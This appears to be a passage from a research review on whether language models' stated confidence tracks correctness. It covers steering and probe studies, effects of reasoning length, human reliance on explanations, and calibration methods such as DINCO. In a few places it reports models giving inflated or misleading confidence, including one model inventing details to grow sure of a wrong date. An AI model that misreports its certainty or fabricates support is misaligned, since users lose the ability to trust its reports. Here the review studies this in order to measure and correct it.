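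$$\text{TSLD} = \frac{1}{6} \sum_{c \in H} \text{logit}(c) - \frac{1}{6} \sum_{c \in L} \text{logit}(c)$$

H contains the high ratings 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 and 99, and L contains the low ratings 0, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. For each rating, the formula uses the logit of its first token. If the high ratings have an average logit of 14 and the low ratings an average of 6, the TSLD is 8, which indicates a strong preference for a high number. In the two models, changes in TSLD correlated with changes in the written rating at 0.82 and 0.73.

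The researchers took each question a model got wrong, replaced the model's answer with the right one, and measured the change in TSLD. They kept the cases where TSLD fell sharply and traced which of the model's connections caused the drop. In the Qwen model, fewer than 0.6% of the connections accounted for most of the drop, and cutting them removed 75 to 79% of the TSLD. The most important components were mainly in the middle and late layers, and most were the same for different sets of questions.

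At first sight this looks like a mechanism that makes models overrate false answers. A control experiment with the Qwen model suggests otherwise. The researchers replaced the model's wrong answers with four kinds of text. One question asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, and the model had answered "architect":

| Replacement | Example | Average change in TSLD |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | politician | −8.50 |
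| Right answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated text of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

A plausible wrong answer lowered the preference for a high rating almost as much as the right answer did, and through the same ten top components. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these components produce a rating that depends on the model's own answer and hardly at all on whether the answer is true.

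The way the cases were selected limits this conclusion. The study kept only questions where the right answer sharply lowered confidence, and excluded those where it raised confidence or made little difference. In the cases it kept, the model's confidence was much higher for its own wrong answer than for the right one, so it is less surprising that other answers also lowered it. In the cases where the right answer raised confidence, none of the top ten components were the same, so some parts of the model may respond to truth in those cases. Kim and Kang, who did not select questions this way, found almost no difference between a model's own wrong answer and the right one.

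The researchers also weakened the top ten components while the models rated their answers. For the Llama model, on questions about little-known and well-known subjects, ECE fell from 0.570 to 0.018. This confirms that the components help produce the high ratings. The drop in ECE doesn't show that the ratings became better at identifying mistakes, because lowering nearly every rating of an overconfident model also reduces ECE. A standard statistical correction of the written ratings, with no change to the model, reduced ECE to 0.008.

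*Unsure but Certain* (2026) describes a similar separation in a diffusion language model, which can revise many tokens together instead of writing from left to right. Steering the model changed how strongly it endorsed its answers to maths problems but did not measurably change its accuracy.

### Confidence and the decision to stand by an answer

A model's "own" answer can mean one that appears in its turn of the conversation or one that it would have chosen itself, and the two have separate effects. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues changed only whose turn an answer appeared in, percentage ratings averaged 18 points higher for answers in the model's own turn. In the two experiments with supplied answers, every answer appeared in the model's turn, so any preference for the model's original answer must have come from the answer's content.

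Stated confidence might also reflect whether the model is ready to act on its answer. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this in two stages. In the first, a model answered a question and rated its confidence. In the second, it saw its answer again and chose either to commit, which meant a fictitious user would see the answer, or to abstain and say "I don't know". The first-stage prompts did not mention this choice.

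Kumaran then compared how well the first-stage rating predicted the model's decision and how well it predicted correctness:

$$\text{gap} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{decision}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

The first AUROC measures how well the rating ranks answers the model committed to above those it withheld. Four models answered two sets of multiple-choice questions without writing out their reasoning. When they rated their confidence in categories such as "almost certain", the gap was positive in all eight combinations of model and question set, ranging from 0.05 to 0.26. The gap for token confidence, which is computed from the probabilities of the option letters, ranged from −0.06 to 0.14, with a median near zero. Token confidence also predicted correctness better, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the category ratings.

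A positive gap doesn't prove that the ratings measure something other than correctness. Suppose a model rates 50 answers at 90% and gets 45 right, and rates another 50 at 60% and gets 30 right, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated. If it commits to every answer rated 90% and withholds the rest, the rating predicts its decisions with an AUROC of 1. The AUROC for correctness is only 0.70, because some of the answers rated 60% are right and some of those rated 90% are wrong. The gap between the two AUROCs is 0.30, even though the ratings are calibrated estimates of correctness.

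To address this problem, Kumaran removed the part of each rating that token confidence could predict. The remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). In the reverse analysis, the part of token confidence that the ratings could not predict was still related to both the decision (0.63) and correctness (0.69). Kumaran concludes that part of verbalized confidence is linked to commitment and is not evidence about the answer.

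Another explanation is that a single false belief affects both the model's stated confidence and its decision to stand by an answer. Someone who wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will state high confidence and stand by the answer, but they are still reporting a belief about what is true. Across many questions, such false beliefs would raise both confidence and commitment without raising accuracy, which is the pattern in the remainder. The analysis shows that ratings and decisions share something unrelated to correctness, but it can't distinguish a readiness to commit from a mistaken sense of being right.

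Results from activations are similar. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe applied just after the answer, before the model had seen the option to abstain, predicted whether the model would abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model answered, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because the decision is the model's own and correctness depends on facts it may not know. Steering provides stronger evidence. Kumaran took the activation pattern associated with verbalized confidence, removed the part it shared with token confidence, and found that subtracting the rest made the model abstain more often.

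In four reasoning models, the gap for verbalized confidence was positive in 15 of 16 model-benchmark combinations, with a median of 0.16. The contrast with token confidence is less clear for these models because their reasoning resolves much of the uncertainty before the final answer, which makes that answer's probability less informative. Verbalized confidence predicted correctness better than token confidence did in four of the seven combinations that allowed a comparison.

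### What confidence does reveal about correctness

Verbalized confidence carries some information about correctness. When Kim and Kang's models rated their own answers, confidence averaged 0.913 for right answers and 0.813 for wrong ones. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) also found verbalized confidence informative in both models it tested.

Much of this information may be about the question rather than the answer, as with the token certainty that Zhou and colleagues measured. That would explain why the AUROC for the models' own answers was 0.702 while the difference between rival answers to the same question was so small.

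Newer models don't always do better. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on judging authors' ages. The correlation between confidence and correctness was only 0.12 for Claude Fable 5, and it was negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and the older GPT-4o, which tended to be more confident when they were wrong. Average confidence ranged from about 62 to 88 out of 100 across the models, so it was a better indicator of which model had answered than of whether the answer was right. This was one unusual task, and models may rate factual answers more accurately.

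Token confidence has stronger support as a measure of evidence. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and Ovsjanikov (2026) tested models that process images on three perceptual tasks and a memory task. If confidence reflects the evidence for a choice, it should rise for right answers and fall for wrong ones as the task gets easier. Confidence measured from the models' answer logits followed this pattern, and when the models could abstain, they withheld low-confidence answers almost optimally.

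Models also use such signals to decide whether to answer, as Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) showed in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. GPT-4o got 63.7% of a set of four-option questions right when it had to answer all of them. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its token confidence on the first pass predicted when it would abstain far better than the question's difficulty or subject did.

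To test whether confidence causes the decision to answer or abstain, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B towards higher or lower confidence. Without steering, it abstained on 28.2% of questions. The strongest low-confidence steering raised that rate to 66.5%, and the strongest high-confidence steering lowered it to 7.0%. With high-confidence steering, the model answered more questions but answered a smaller share of them correctly, 53.7% instead of 59.2%.

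This is strong evidence that changing these activations changes the decision, but weaker evidence that they represent confidence alone. The researchers built the steering pattern from the difference between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for abstaining, so some of the pattern may have been a tendency to abstain. They also built it from token probabilities, not verbalized confidence. But verbalized confidence helped predict abstention in all four models they tested, even after they controlled for token confidence. The stated number therefore reflects something that matters to the model's behaviour, although token confidence is the better guide to correctness.

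### Plausibility, commitment and story coherence

Plausibility, commitment and story coherence are distinct, because an experimenter can change each while holding the others fixed. These studies can still give the impression that a model's confidence measures one general sense that an answer seems right.

Plausibility is how well an answer suits the question. Even without a story, "an electrical fault" is a plausible cause of a warehouse fire and "board game" is not. The supplied-answer experiments show that plausibility strongly affects stated confidence.

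Commitment is the model's tendency to stand by an answer. It can change while the words stay the same, as when steering Gemma 3's activations made it withhold answers it would otherwise have given. Plausibility also can't explain why answers get higher ratings when they appear in the model's own turn.

None of these experiments varied the coherence of a story. Their questions were mostly short and factual, and an answer such as a date or an option letter is too simple to be more or less coherent. The closest result is the effect of wording in Kim and Kang's experiment, but using a more familiar name doesn't add detail to a story.

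The three could still be causally connected. A coherent story might make its conclusion seem more plausible, which could strengthen the signal after the answer and lead the model both to state a higher number and to stand by its answer. The experiments support the later steps but did not test the first. Kumaran leaves open which cues models use to form their confidence, but suggests they might include fluency, ease of generation and the strength of a match to familiar patterns, all of which a coherent story could affect.

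One way to test the first link would be to combine the linked and unlinked details about the watchman's sandwich with a fixed answer, "an electrical fault". The experimenter would present the answer either as the model's own or as the user's, and ask how likely it is to be correct. The average ratings might look like this:

| Details in the report | Model's own answer | User's answer |
|---|---|---|
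| Unlinked | 60% | 42% |
| Linked | 66% | 48% |

In this example, linked details add 6 points whoever gave the answer, and the model rates its own answer 18 points higher whichever details the report contains. Coherence and ownership therefore have separate effects. If linked details raised only the ratings of the model's own answer, coherence would matter only when the model had already committed to an answer.

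With an open-weight model, the experimenter could also take the activations at the line break after the answer in the linked version and copy them into the unlinked one. If the rating rose from 60% to about 66%, the story would be affecting the rating through the same confidence signal that forms after a short factual answer. If it stayed at 60%, the details would be affecting the rating in some other way.

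## How a model's own reasoning changes its confidence

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so when they rate their confidence, their context includes their own reasoning toward the answer. Reasoning that compares rival answers should make confidence a better guide to whether the answer is right, but reasoning that only collects support for the first answer may raise confidence whether or not that answer is right, as a one-sided story might.

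### When a rise in confidence is justified

Reasoning adds no new facts, but it can show a model what its facts imply. For a calibrated reasoner, it shouldn't change confidence in a fixed claim on average:

$$\sum_{r} P(r) \, P(H \mid r) = P(H)$$

Here H is the claim and each r is a line of reasoning the model might produce. Suppose a model gives arson and an electrical fault 50% each. If its reasoning raises arson to 80% half the time and lowers it to 20% the other half, its average confidence in arson is still 50%.

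Confidence in the *final answer* can still rise, because the model chooses that answer after reasoning. In this example, the model always ends up 80% confident in one cause or the other, which is justified if it is right 80% of the time. It is also 80% confident when it is wrong, so higher confidence in wrong answers doesn't prove that reasoning has misled it. Testing for that requires comparing the rise in confidence with the change in accuracy.

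### Forcing a model to reason for longer

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, gave 270 open-ended questions, mostly about facts or maths, to a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. They controlled the length of its reasoning by cutting it off at a set number of tokens, or by adding "Wait" when it ended early.

With no reasoning, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, AUROC rose to 0.80 and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. Longer reasoning raised AUROC to as much as 0.88. Average confidence stayed near 95% for right answers and fell to about 80% for wrong ones, so the model ranked its answers better but was still far too confident in its mistakes.

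They compared these ratings with semantic entropy, a relative of sampling confidence. The model answers each question ten times without reasoning, and another model groups the answers by meaning. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the entropy is:

$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Ten matching answers give an entropy of 0, and an even split between two answers gives 1. Ten short answers used about as many tokens as one answer with some 220 tokens of reasoning, which allows a comparison at equal cost:

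| Questions | Method | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Verbalized, no reasoning | 51% | 0.66 |
| Facts | Verbalized, about 220 tokens | 53% | 0.84 |
| Facts | Semantic entropy | 47% | 0.89 |
| Maths | Verbalized, no reasoning | 27% | 0.59 |
| Maths | Verbalized, about 220 tokens | 56% | 0.73 |
| Maths | Semantic entropy | 25% | 0.86 |

On factual questions, the confidence ratings improved while accuracy hardly changed, so the improvement did not come from better answers. On maths questions, verbalized confidence needed about 3,500 tokens of reasoning to come close to semantic entropy.

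### Can another model read the confidence from the text?

Podolak and Verma then showed the reasoning to a different model, GPT-4o-mini, and had it predict which answer the first model would choose. The entropy of GPT-4o-mini's predictions separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.841, close to the 0.851 for the first model's own ratings.

GPT-4o-mini couldn't see the first model's activations, so it could use only the text and its own knowledge. Podolak and Verma conclude that the first model has no separate measure of its uncertainty, and that its rating may just summarize the alternatives in its reasoning. If the reasoning goes back and forth between Cambridge and Oxford, for example, a careful reader would expect a lower rating.

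The result supports the idea of a summary, but it has other possible explanations. The prompt told the first model to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned, and in the published example it wrote "My confidence is high". GPT-4o-mini may have been influenced by such remarks, which could come from a judgment inside the first model. The researchers also had the right answer added to the list of options. If the first model had never mentioned that answer, the list gained an extra option, which could raise the entropy for wrong answers. The two scores had a rank correlation of only 0.57, so they often differed on individual questions.

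Models may have some sense of uncertainty separate from their written reasoning. Even without reasoning, their confidence ratings on factual questions were better than chance. The steering experiments on Gemma 3 27B also found a confidence signal right after short answers, before the model had written anything about its confidence.

### Removing the alternatives

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with versions that don't reason at length. The reasoning models had better calibration and discrimination in 33 of 36 comparisons. That count is probably inflated, because the main results list identical figures for two of the six models on every dataset. The advantage doesn't depend on accuracy alone. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was 7 points less accurate than its counterpart, but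 its calibration error (ECE) was 0.037 lower and its discrimination score (AUROC) was 0.078 higher.

To find out which parts of the reasoning matter, Yoon and colleagues edited the text that one model had written and asked it for a new answer and rating. In one example, the model wonders which country awards the Order of the Elephant. It settles on Denmark after considering Britain, Canada, Sweden and Norway. The one-sided version keeps only the few sentences that support Denmark. These are the results on trivia questions:

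| Reasoning the model saw | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the part that assesses its confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases such as "maybe" | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Only the steps that support the answer | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

One-sided reasoning left the model about as badly calibrated as no reasoning at all, although accuracy did not fall. The model was almost certainly overconfident. On a harder set of questions, it answered 50% correctly with one-sided reasoning, and its expected calibration error was 0.341. To be underconfident by that much, it would have had to give confidence ratings far below 50%, and it rarely gave any below 55%.

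Among the experiments on reasoning, this one best supports the hypothesis. The one-sided account is more coherent than the original because every part of it points to the same answer. It is also shorter, so extra length or detail can't explain the overconfidence.

But the edit removed information along with the inconsistency. A plausible rival is a reason for doubt, and the edited reasoning no longer showed that the model had considered one. The one-sided version of the Denmark example also drops remarks such as "I'm not 100% certain". Removing only such phrases raised ECE to 0.109, so their removal may account for much of the effect. A version that kept the rivals and the doubts but put them in a tidier order would test coherence better.

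Models that don't normally reason at length also became better calibrated when shown examples of such reasoning. With three examples, GLM-4's expected calibration error on trivia fell from 0.150 to 0.029. Forcing reasoning models to continue after they would have stopped did not reliably improve calibration, and Yoon and colleagues suggest that the quality of the reasoning matters more than its length.

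### When the reasoning already contains the answer

Reasoning affects token confidence differently, because the model usually writes the answer in its reasoning before giving it formally. The formal answer may then get a high probability just because the model can copy it, as with GPT-3.5 and the wrong worked solutions.

In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested this with models that answer questions about images. In 3,900 cases where the reasoning of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model mentioned its final answer, they replaced each mention with a blank marker and recalculated the probability of the same answer. As a control, they blanked out an equal number of random tokens.

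They measured how well the probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one:

| Text before the answer | Prediction rejection ratio |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 |
| Full reasoning | 0.141 |
| Reasoning with the answer blanked out | 0.475 |
| Reasoning with random tokens blanked out | 0.210 |

The last three rows show ratings of identical answers, so differences in accuracy can't explain the results. Mentions of the answer had made token confidence much less informative, which suggests that copying is a more likely cause than a convincing story.

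The other measures remained more reliable after reasoning. Reasoning did not systematically raise the probability of "yes" when Welch and colleagues asked the model whether its answer was correct. Sampling confidence, which is based on agreement between separate samples, often improved. On visual maths problems, its rejection ratio rose from 0.345 to 0.684 with reasoning, while the ratio for the answer's token probability fell from 0.432 to 0.219. Separate samples can reach different conclusions, so their disagreement still reveals uncertainty that no longer shows at the end of a single line of reasoning.

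Longer reasoning went with lower confidence on every measure, after adjusting for whether the answer was right. Harder questions probably need more reasoning, so this doesn't show that length itself lowers confidence, but it also doesn't support the idea that a longer explanation raises it. In the Shakespeare experiment, however, irrelevant text slightly raised a model's confidence in unchanged reasoning.

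### Do particular phrases raise confidence?

Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, looked for wording in models' reasoning that is associated with high confidence. Nine open-weight models reasoned about 21,500 multiple-choice questions. The researchers added "So, the answer is" to the reasoning and measured the probability of the chosen option, so they studied token confidence rather than verbalized confidence.

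They counted phrases of one to five words in each piece of reasoning and used the counts to predict confidence. The method, called Lasso regression, chooses the weights β that minimize:

$$\frac{1}{2D} \sum_{i=1}^{D} \Big( y_i - \sum_j f_{ij} \beta_j \Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |\beta_j|$$

D is the number of pieces of reasoning, y_i is the confidence after piece i, and f_ij is how often phrase j appears in that piece, adjusted for length. The second term penalizes large weights and sets many to zero, which leaves the phrases that help most with the prediction. In the R1 version of Llama, "wait" and "hmm" predicted higher confidence and "perhaps" predicted lower confidence. The same phrase often had opposite effects in different models.

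A second regression tried to predict whether the answer was right, but mostly failed. It found that most phrases linked to confidence had no link to accuracy, which is therefore only weak evidence that confidence follows the wording of the reasoning more than its quality. For R1 Llama, the regression's AUROC was 0.500 at every phrase length, no better than chance, so it couldn't have detected a link. For GPT-oss, it reached 0.767 with single words, so wording does carry some information about accuracy in at least one model.

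The researchers then told the models to avoid the five phrases that most strongly predicted high confidence. ECE fell in seven of the nine models, and Ozaki and colleagues report that this improved calibration without a drop in performance. Their own figures contradict that for several models:

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Llama | 0.245 | 0.079 | 62.0% | 25.1% |
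| R1 Qwen3 | 0.198 | 0.166 | 75.9% | 82.6% |
| Phi-4 (reasoning) | 0.199 | 0.194 | 79.5% | 73.4% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.121 | 0.146 | 38.2% | 28.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.329 | 0.205 | 27.4% | 50.1% |

R1 Llama had the lowest ECE after the change because it was practically guessing, with an accuracy of 25.1% on questions that mostly had four options. Its average confidence was at most 33%, since the gap between average confidence and accuracy can't exceed the ECE. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.691 to 0.528, so although it was better calibrated, it lost most of its ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Overall, accuracy fell in four models and rose in five.

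A further test weakens the claim that these phrases cause overconfidence. ECE fell in five of the nine models when the researchers told them to *use* the phrases, although the claim predicts that it would rise. For R1 Qwen3, it fell to 0.166 when the model was told to avoid the phrases and to 0.167 when it was told to use them. Either instruction seems to change how these models reason, so the results can't be attributed to the phrases alone.

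### When more reasoning helps

Whether more reasoning improves calibration seems to depend on whether it helps the model find the answer. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason at low, medium and high depth. On hard science questions, going from low to high depth raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, accuracy rose only a little and ECE rose much more.

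They also looked at questions that a model got wrong at every depth. Accuracy on these is zero, so ECE equals average confidence. Average confidence rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. A gain in overall accuracy could justify some increase in confidence on wrong answers, but the gain on SimpleQA was too small to justify these increases.

This seems to conflict with Podolak and Verma's result that reasoning improved confidence on factual questions without making answers more accurate. But they started from no reasoning and measured how well confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones, whereas Mei and colleagues measured calibration in models that were already reasoning. If longer reasoning raised an overconfident model's confidence from 80% to 90% for right answers and from 75% to 80% for wrong ones, calibration would get worse, but the gap in confidence between right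 and wrong answers would widen.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) includes an example of confidence growing without new evidence. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was trying to recall when a researcher received an honour. It first wrote "maybe in 2005", then made up supporting details and became "fairly sure" of the same wrong year. This fits the hypothesis that stated confidence follows the coherence of a story, but a single example can't show how common the pattern is or whether the invented details caused the change.

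In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) had models guess how much confidence climate scientists had assigned to statements in official reports. As the limit on Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning rose from 0 to 384 tokens, its overestimate of the scientists' confidence grew from 6% to 21.3%. With web search, its accuracy rose from 45.0% to 88.3%, but the reports print the confidence level beside each statement, so the model may have looked up the answers. The model was also judging other people's confidence, and reasoning may affect its confidence in its own answers differently.

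Checking a model's reasoning can improve its calibration if the checker looks for faults. Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and asked how likely the original answer was to be right. Asking the copy to find flaws improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially on SimpleQA, but a neutral request slightly increased the average expected calibration error. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident when it reviewed its reasoning.

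Reasoning helps most when a model has enough information to compare plausible answers and would otherwise reply at once. A few hundred tokens of reasoning can then make its stated confidence much more informative, provided the reasoning continues to consider competing answers and doubts. If the model lacks a necessary fact, further reasoning may only add support for a guess, much as step-by-step reasoning led small models to accept more unsupported rumours.

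## Reporting uncertainty honestly

Users have to judge a model's answer from its text, however the model arrived at its confidence. The text often explains the answer without giving a numerical confidence, so users estimate for themselves how likely the answer is to be right.

### Longer explanations make readers more confident

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had 301 people read models' answers and estimate the probability that each was correct. When the answers came with the models' default explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had AUROCs of about 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' token confidence in the same answers had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78.

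On multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy. The choice of questions may exaggerate this, because the researchers included unusually many that the models were unsure about. The two models got only 50% and 55% of the questions right, and readers who expected an ordinary mix would have guessed too high.

To test the effect of length, the researchers had the models write three versions of each explanation. The barest version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure", with a median of 9 words. The short version added a brief reason (24 to 34 words), and the long version had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. People became more confident with each increase in length, but they did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.57 for the barest version and 0.54 for the long one.

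Oskamp found the same pattern in judges who read more and more about one man. Neither study compared the long text with an equally long but incoherent one, so readers may have responded to the number of words, the number of reasons or the coherence of the argument.

Newer studies mostly compare an explanation with no explanation, rather than a long one with a short one. In Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 320 people predicted students' exam results or adults' incomes with help from GPT-4o. People followed the model's prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation, but their accuracy did not detectably change. An exploratory analysis suggests this is because they followed both right and wrong predictions more often. Extremely persuasive wording did not increase reliance further.

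*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found evidence against an effect of length, as the average length of a chatbot's answers did not predict how much it persuaded people. However, personalizing the answers added only 21 words, whereas the explanations in the earlier study ranged from about 9 words to more than 100.

According to *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but inconsistencies in an explanation made them rely less on wrong ones. Looking for inconsistencies doesn't help readers when a wrong answer has a consistent explanation.

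### Arguments for and against

An explanation that also argues against the answer may help more. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 people eight hard science and maths problems each, with an AI answer that was right half the time. The participants had finished high school but could rarely solve the problems themselves. The acceptance rates below follow from the study's published accuracy figures:

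| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer with arguments for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer with the model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Answer with a summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Answer with arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

Compared with the answer alone, the two-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 7 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 6. The summary changed these rates in the same directions, but by only 4 points and 1 point. Each row is based on only 25 people and about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so differences of 5 or 10 points could be due to chance.

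Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest (47.3%) when people saw no explanation, and 43.9% when they saw one-sided explanations. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that one-sided explanations increase false trust. One-sided explanations led people to accept more wrong answers, but they increased acceptance of right answers even more.

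### Words such as "probably"

In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people were much less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure". When the researchers kept only the ratings for which this wording matched the model's token confidence, people's confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

For this to work, a model has to use its uncertainty words consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They checked whether each model used a word like "probably" for about the same level of confidence every time, even if that level differed from what people take the word to mean.

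To measure this, they took every sentence in which a model used a given phrase and checked what share of newly sampled answers agreed with that sentence. The average share is the phrase's sampling confidence. If "probably" averages 0.9 on trivia and 0.65 on medical questions, a reader who learned its meaning from the trivia answers would be 25 percentage points too confident in the medical ones.

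GPT-5 showed a gap of about that size. When a phrase's average on one set of questions was used to predict the sampling confidence of new sentences, the error was 0.11 for sentences from the same set and 0.26 for sentences from a different one. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked more stable, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12, but mainly because confidence hardly varied between its phrases. The spread was only about 8% of the average, so "possibly" and "almost certainly" could have meant nearly the same thing.

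Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order across question sets, but much of this consistency came from sentences with no uncertainty phrase. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. A reader can therefore learn something from whether this model hedges, but much less from which phrase it uses.

The study compares the confidence a model expresses in words with how often it gives the same answer when sampled repeatedly, not with its accuracy. If a model always gave the same wrong answer without hedging, its wording would count as consistent with its confidence.

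### A false report or the wrong quantity

A stated confidence of 90% can be misleading in two ways. First, it may misstate the model's confidence: the activations may contain a usable estimate that the answer is only 60% likely to be right, while training has taught the model to write high numbers regardless. Second, the number may accurately reflect something inside the model other than the probability of being right, such as how well the answer suits the question. The report is then sincere only in the limited sense that it doesn't omit a better estimate, because the model has none.

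If stated confidence misreports the model's internal estimate, the remedy is to train the model to state that estimate. Such training changes nothing if stated confidence already faithfully reflects an internal signal that tracks the wrong quantity. In that case, the signal has to be replaced. Kumaran found evidence of a link between stated confidence and commitment, which suggests that the signal tracks the wrong quantity.

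Models also appear to have information about whether their answers are correct that their stated confidence doesn't reflect. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict correctness from a model's activations just before it answered. On trivia questions, Qwen3-14B's verbalized confidence had an expected calibration error of 0.178, compared with 0.015 for the probe. On SimpleQA, a much harder set that the probe had not been trained on, the error was 0.661 for verbalized confidence and 0.075 for the probe.

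So the activations held information about correctness that wasn't reflected in the stated numbers. This doesn't prove that the model misreported its own estimate. The researchers fitted the probe using answers they had already marked right or wrong, and the model may never have combined that information into an estimate.

Developers' published guidelines say models should express uncertainty honestly, but don't specify which quantity they should report. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the model should be calibrated and open about its confidence. The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from 2024, focuses more on consequences and ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

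That ranking doesn't determine when a model should hedge. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 points. A model that is 60% sure expects 0.4 points from a confident answer and 0.2 from a hedged one, so it should sound confident. If a confident wrong answer loses 10 points instead, hedging is better until the model is 90% sure. A model that hedges correctly under either set of scores will still mislead people if its 90% confidence comes from how well a story fits together.

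### Asking about rival answers separately

One way to correct an inflated confidence estimate is to compare it with the model's confidence in other answers. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance that an electrical fault caused a warehouse fire. In separate conversations, it gives 80% to arson and 70% to lightning. Only one can be the cause, but the three add up to 240%. Dividing each number by 2.4 lowers the electrical fault to 37.5%.

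This is a simplified version of DINCO, short for Distractor-Normalized Coherence, which Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) describe in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*. They assume that a model's confidence in every rival answer to a question is inflated by about the same factor, so that dividing by the total removes it. The model writes the rivals itself, and the full formula is:

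$$\text{normalized}(c_0) = \frac{f(c_0)}{\max\left(1,\; f(c_0) + \sum_{c} f(c)\, w_{\text{unique}}(c)\, w_{\text{contra}}(c)\right)}$$

f is the model's confidence in a claim, c₀ is the original answer and each c is a rival. The two weights come from a small separate model that estimates whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. The first weight reduces the influence of rivals that repeat each other, and the second does the same for rivals that could be true alongside the original answer. "Faulty wiring" would therefore have little influence as a rival to "an electrical fault".

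The formula leaves confidence unchanged if the total is below 1, so this step can lower confidence but never raise it. DINCO then averages the result with sampling confidence. If three of five sampled answers blamed an electrical fault, sampling confidence would be 0.6, and averaging it with 0.375 would give a final score of about 0.49.

The method is based on the idea that models are suggestible, meaning that a model that knows little about a topic is more willing to accept a claim after reading it. To check this, Wang and Stengel-Eskin asked Qwen3-8B about ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions and added up its confidence in the candidates for each question. If the model's confidence reflected its lack of knowledge, it would be low for every candidate on the questions it got wrong, and those totals would be lower than on the questions it got right. Many of them were near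 zero, but their mean and median were higher than on the questions it got right.

The result fits suggestibility, in which reading a claim raises the model's confidence in it, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the model rates how plausible each candidate sounds. Kim and Kang's experiments also suggest the simpler explanation, since models gave similar ratings to right answers and plausible wrong ones. To show suggestibility, researchers would have to measure confidence in the claim without presenting it. The correction can work under either explanation.

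In the main tests, the researchers measured token confidence with a yes-or-no question about each answer. They also tested a text-only version, with written numbers, for models whose probabilities users can't see. These are some of the results, with ECE first and AUROC second:

| Model and questions | One question about the answer | Sampling confidence | DINCO | Text-only DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
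| Qwen3-8B, trivia | 0.240 / 0.817 | 0.236 / 0.785 | 0.097 / 0.879 | not tested |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 0.547 / 0.644 | 0.220 / 0.750 | 0.089 / 0.786 | 0.161 / 0.605 |
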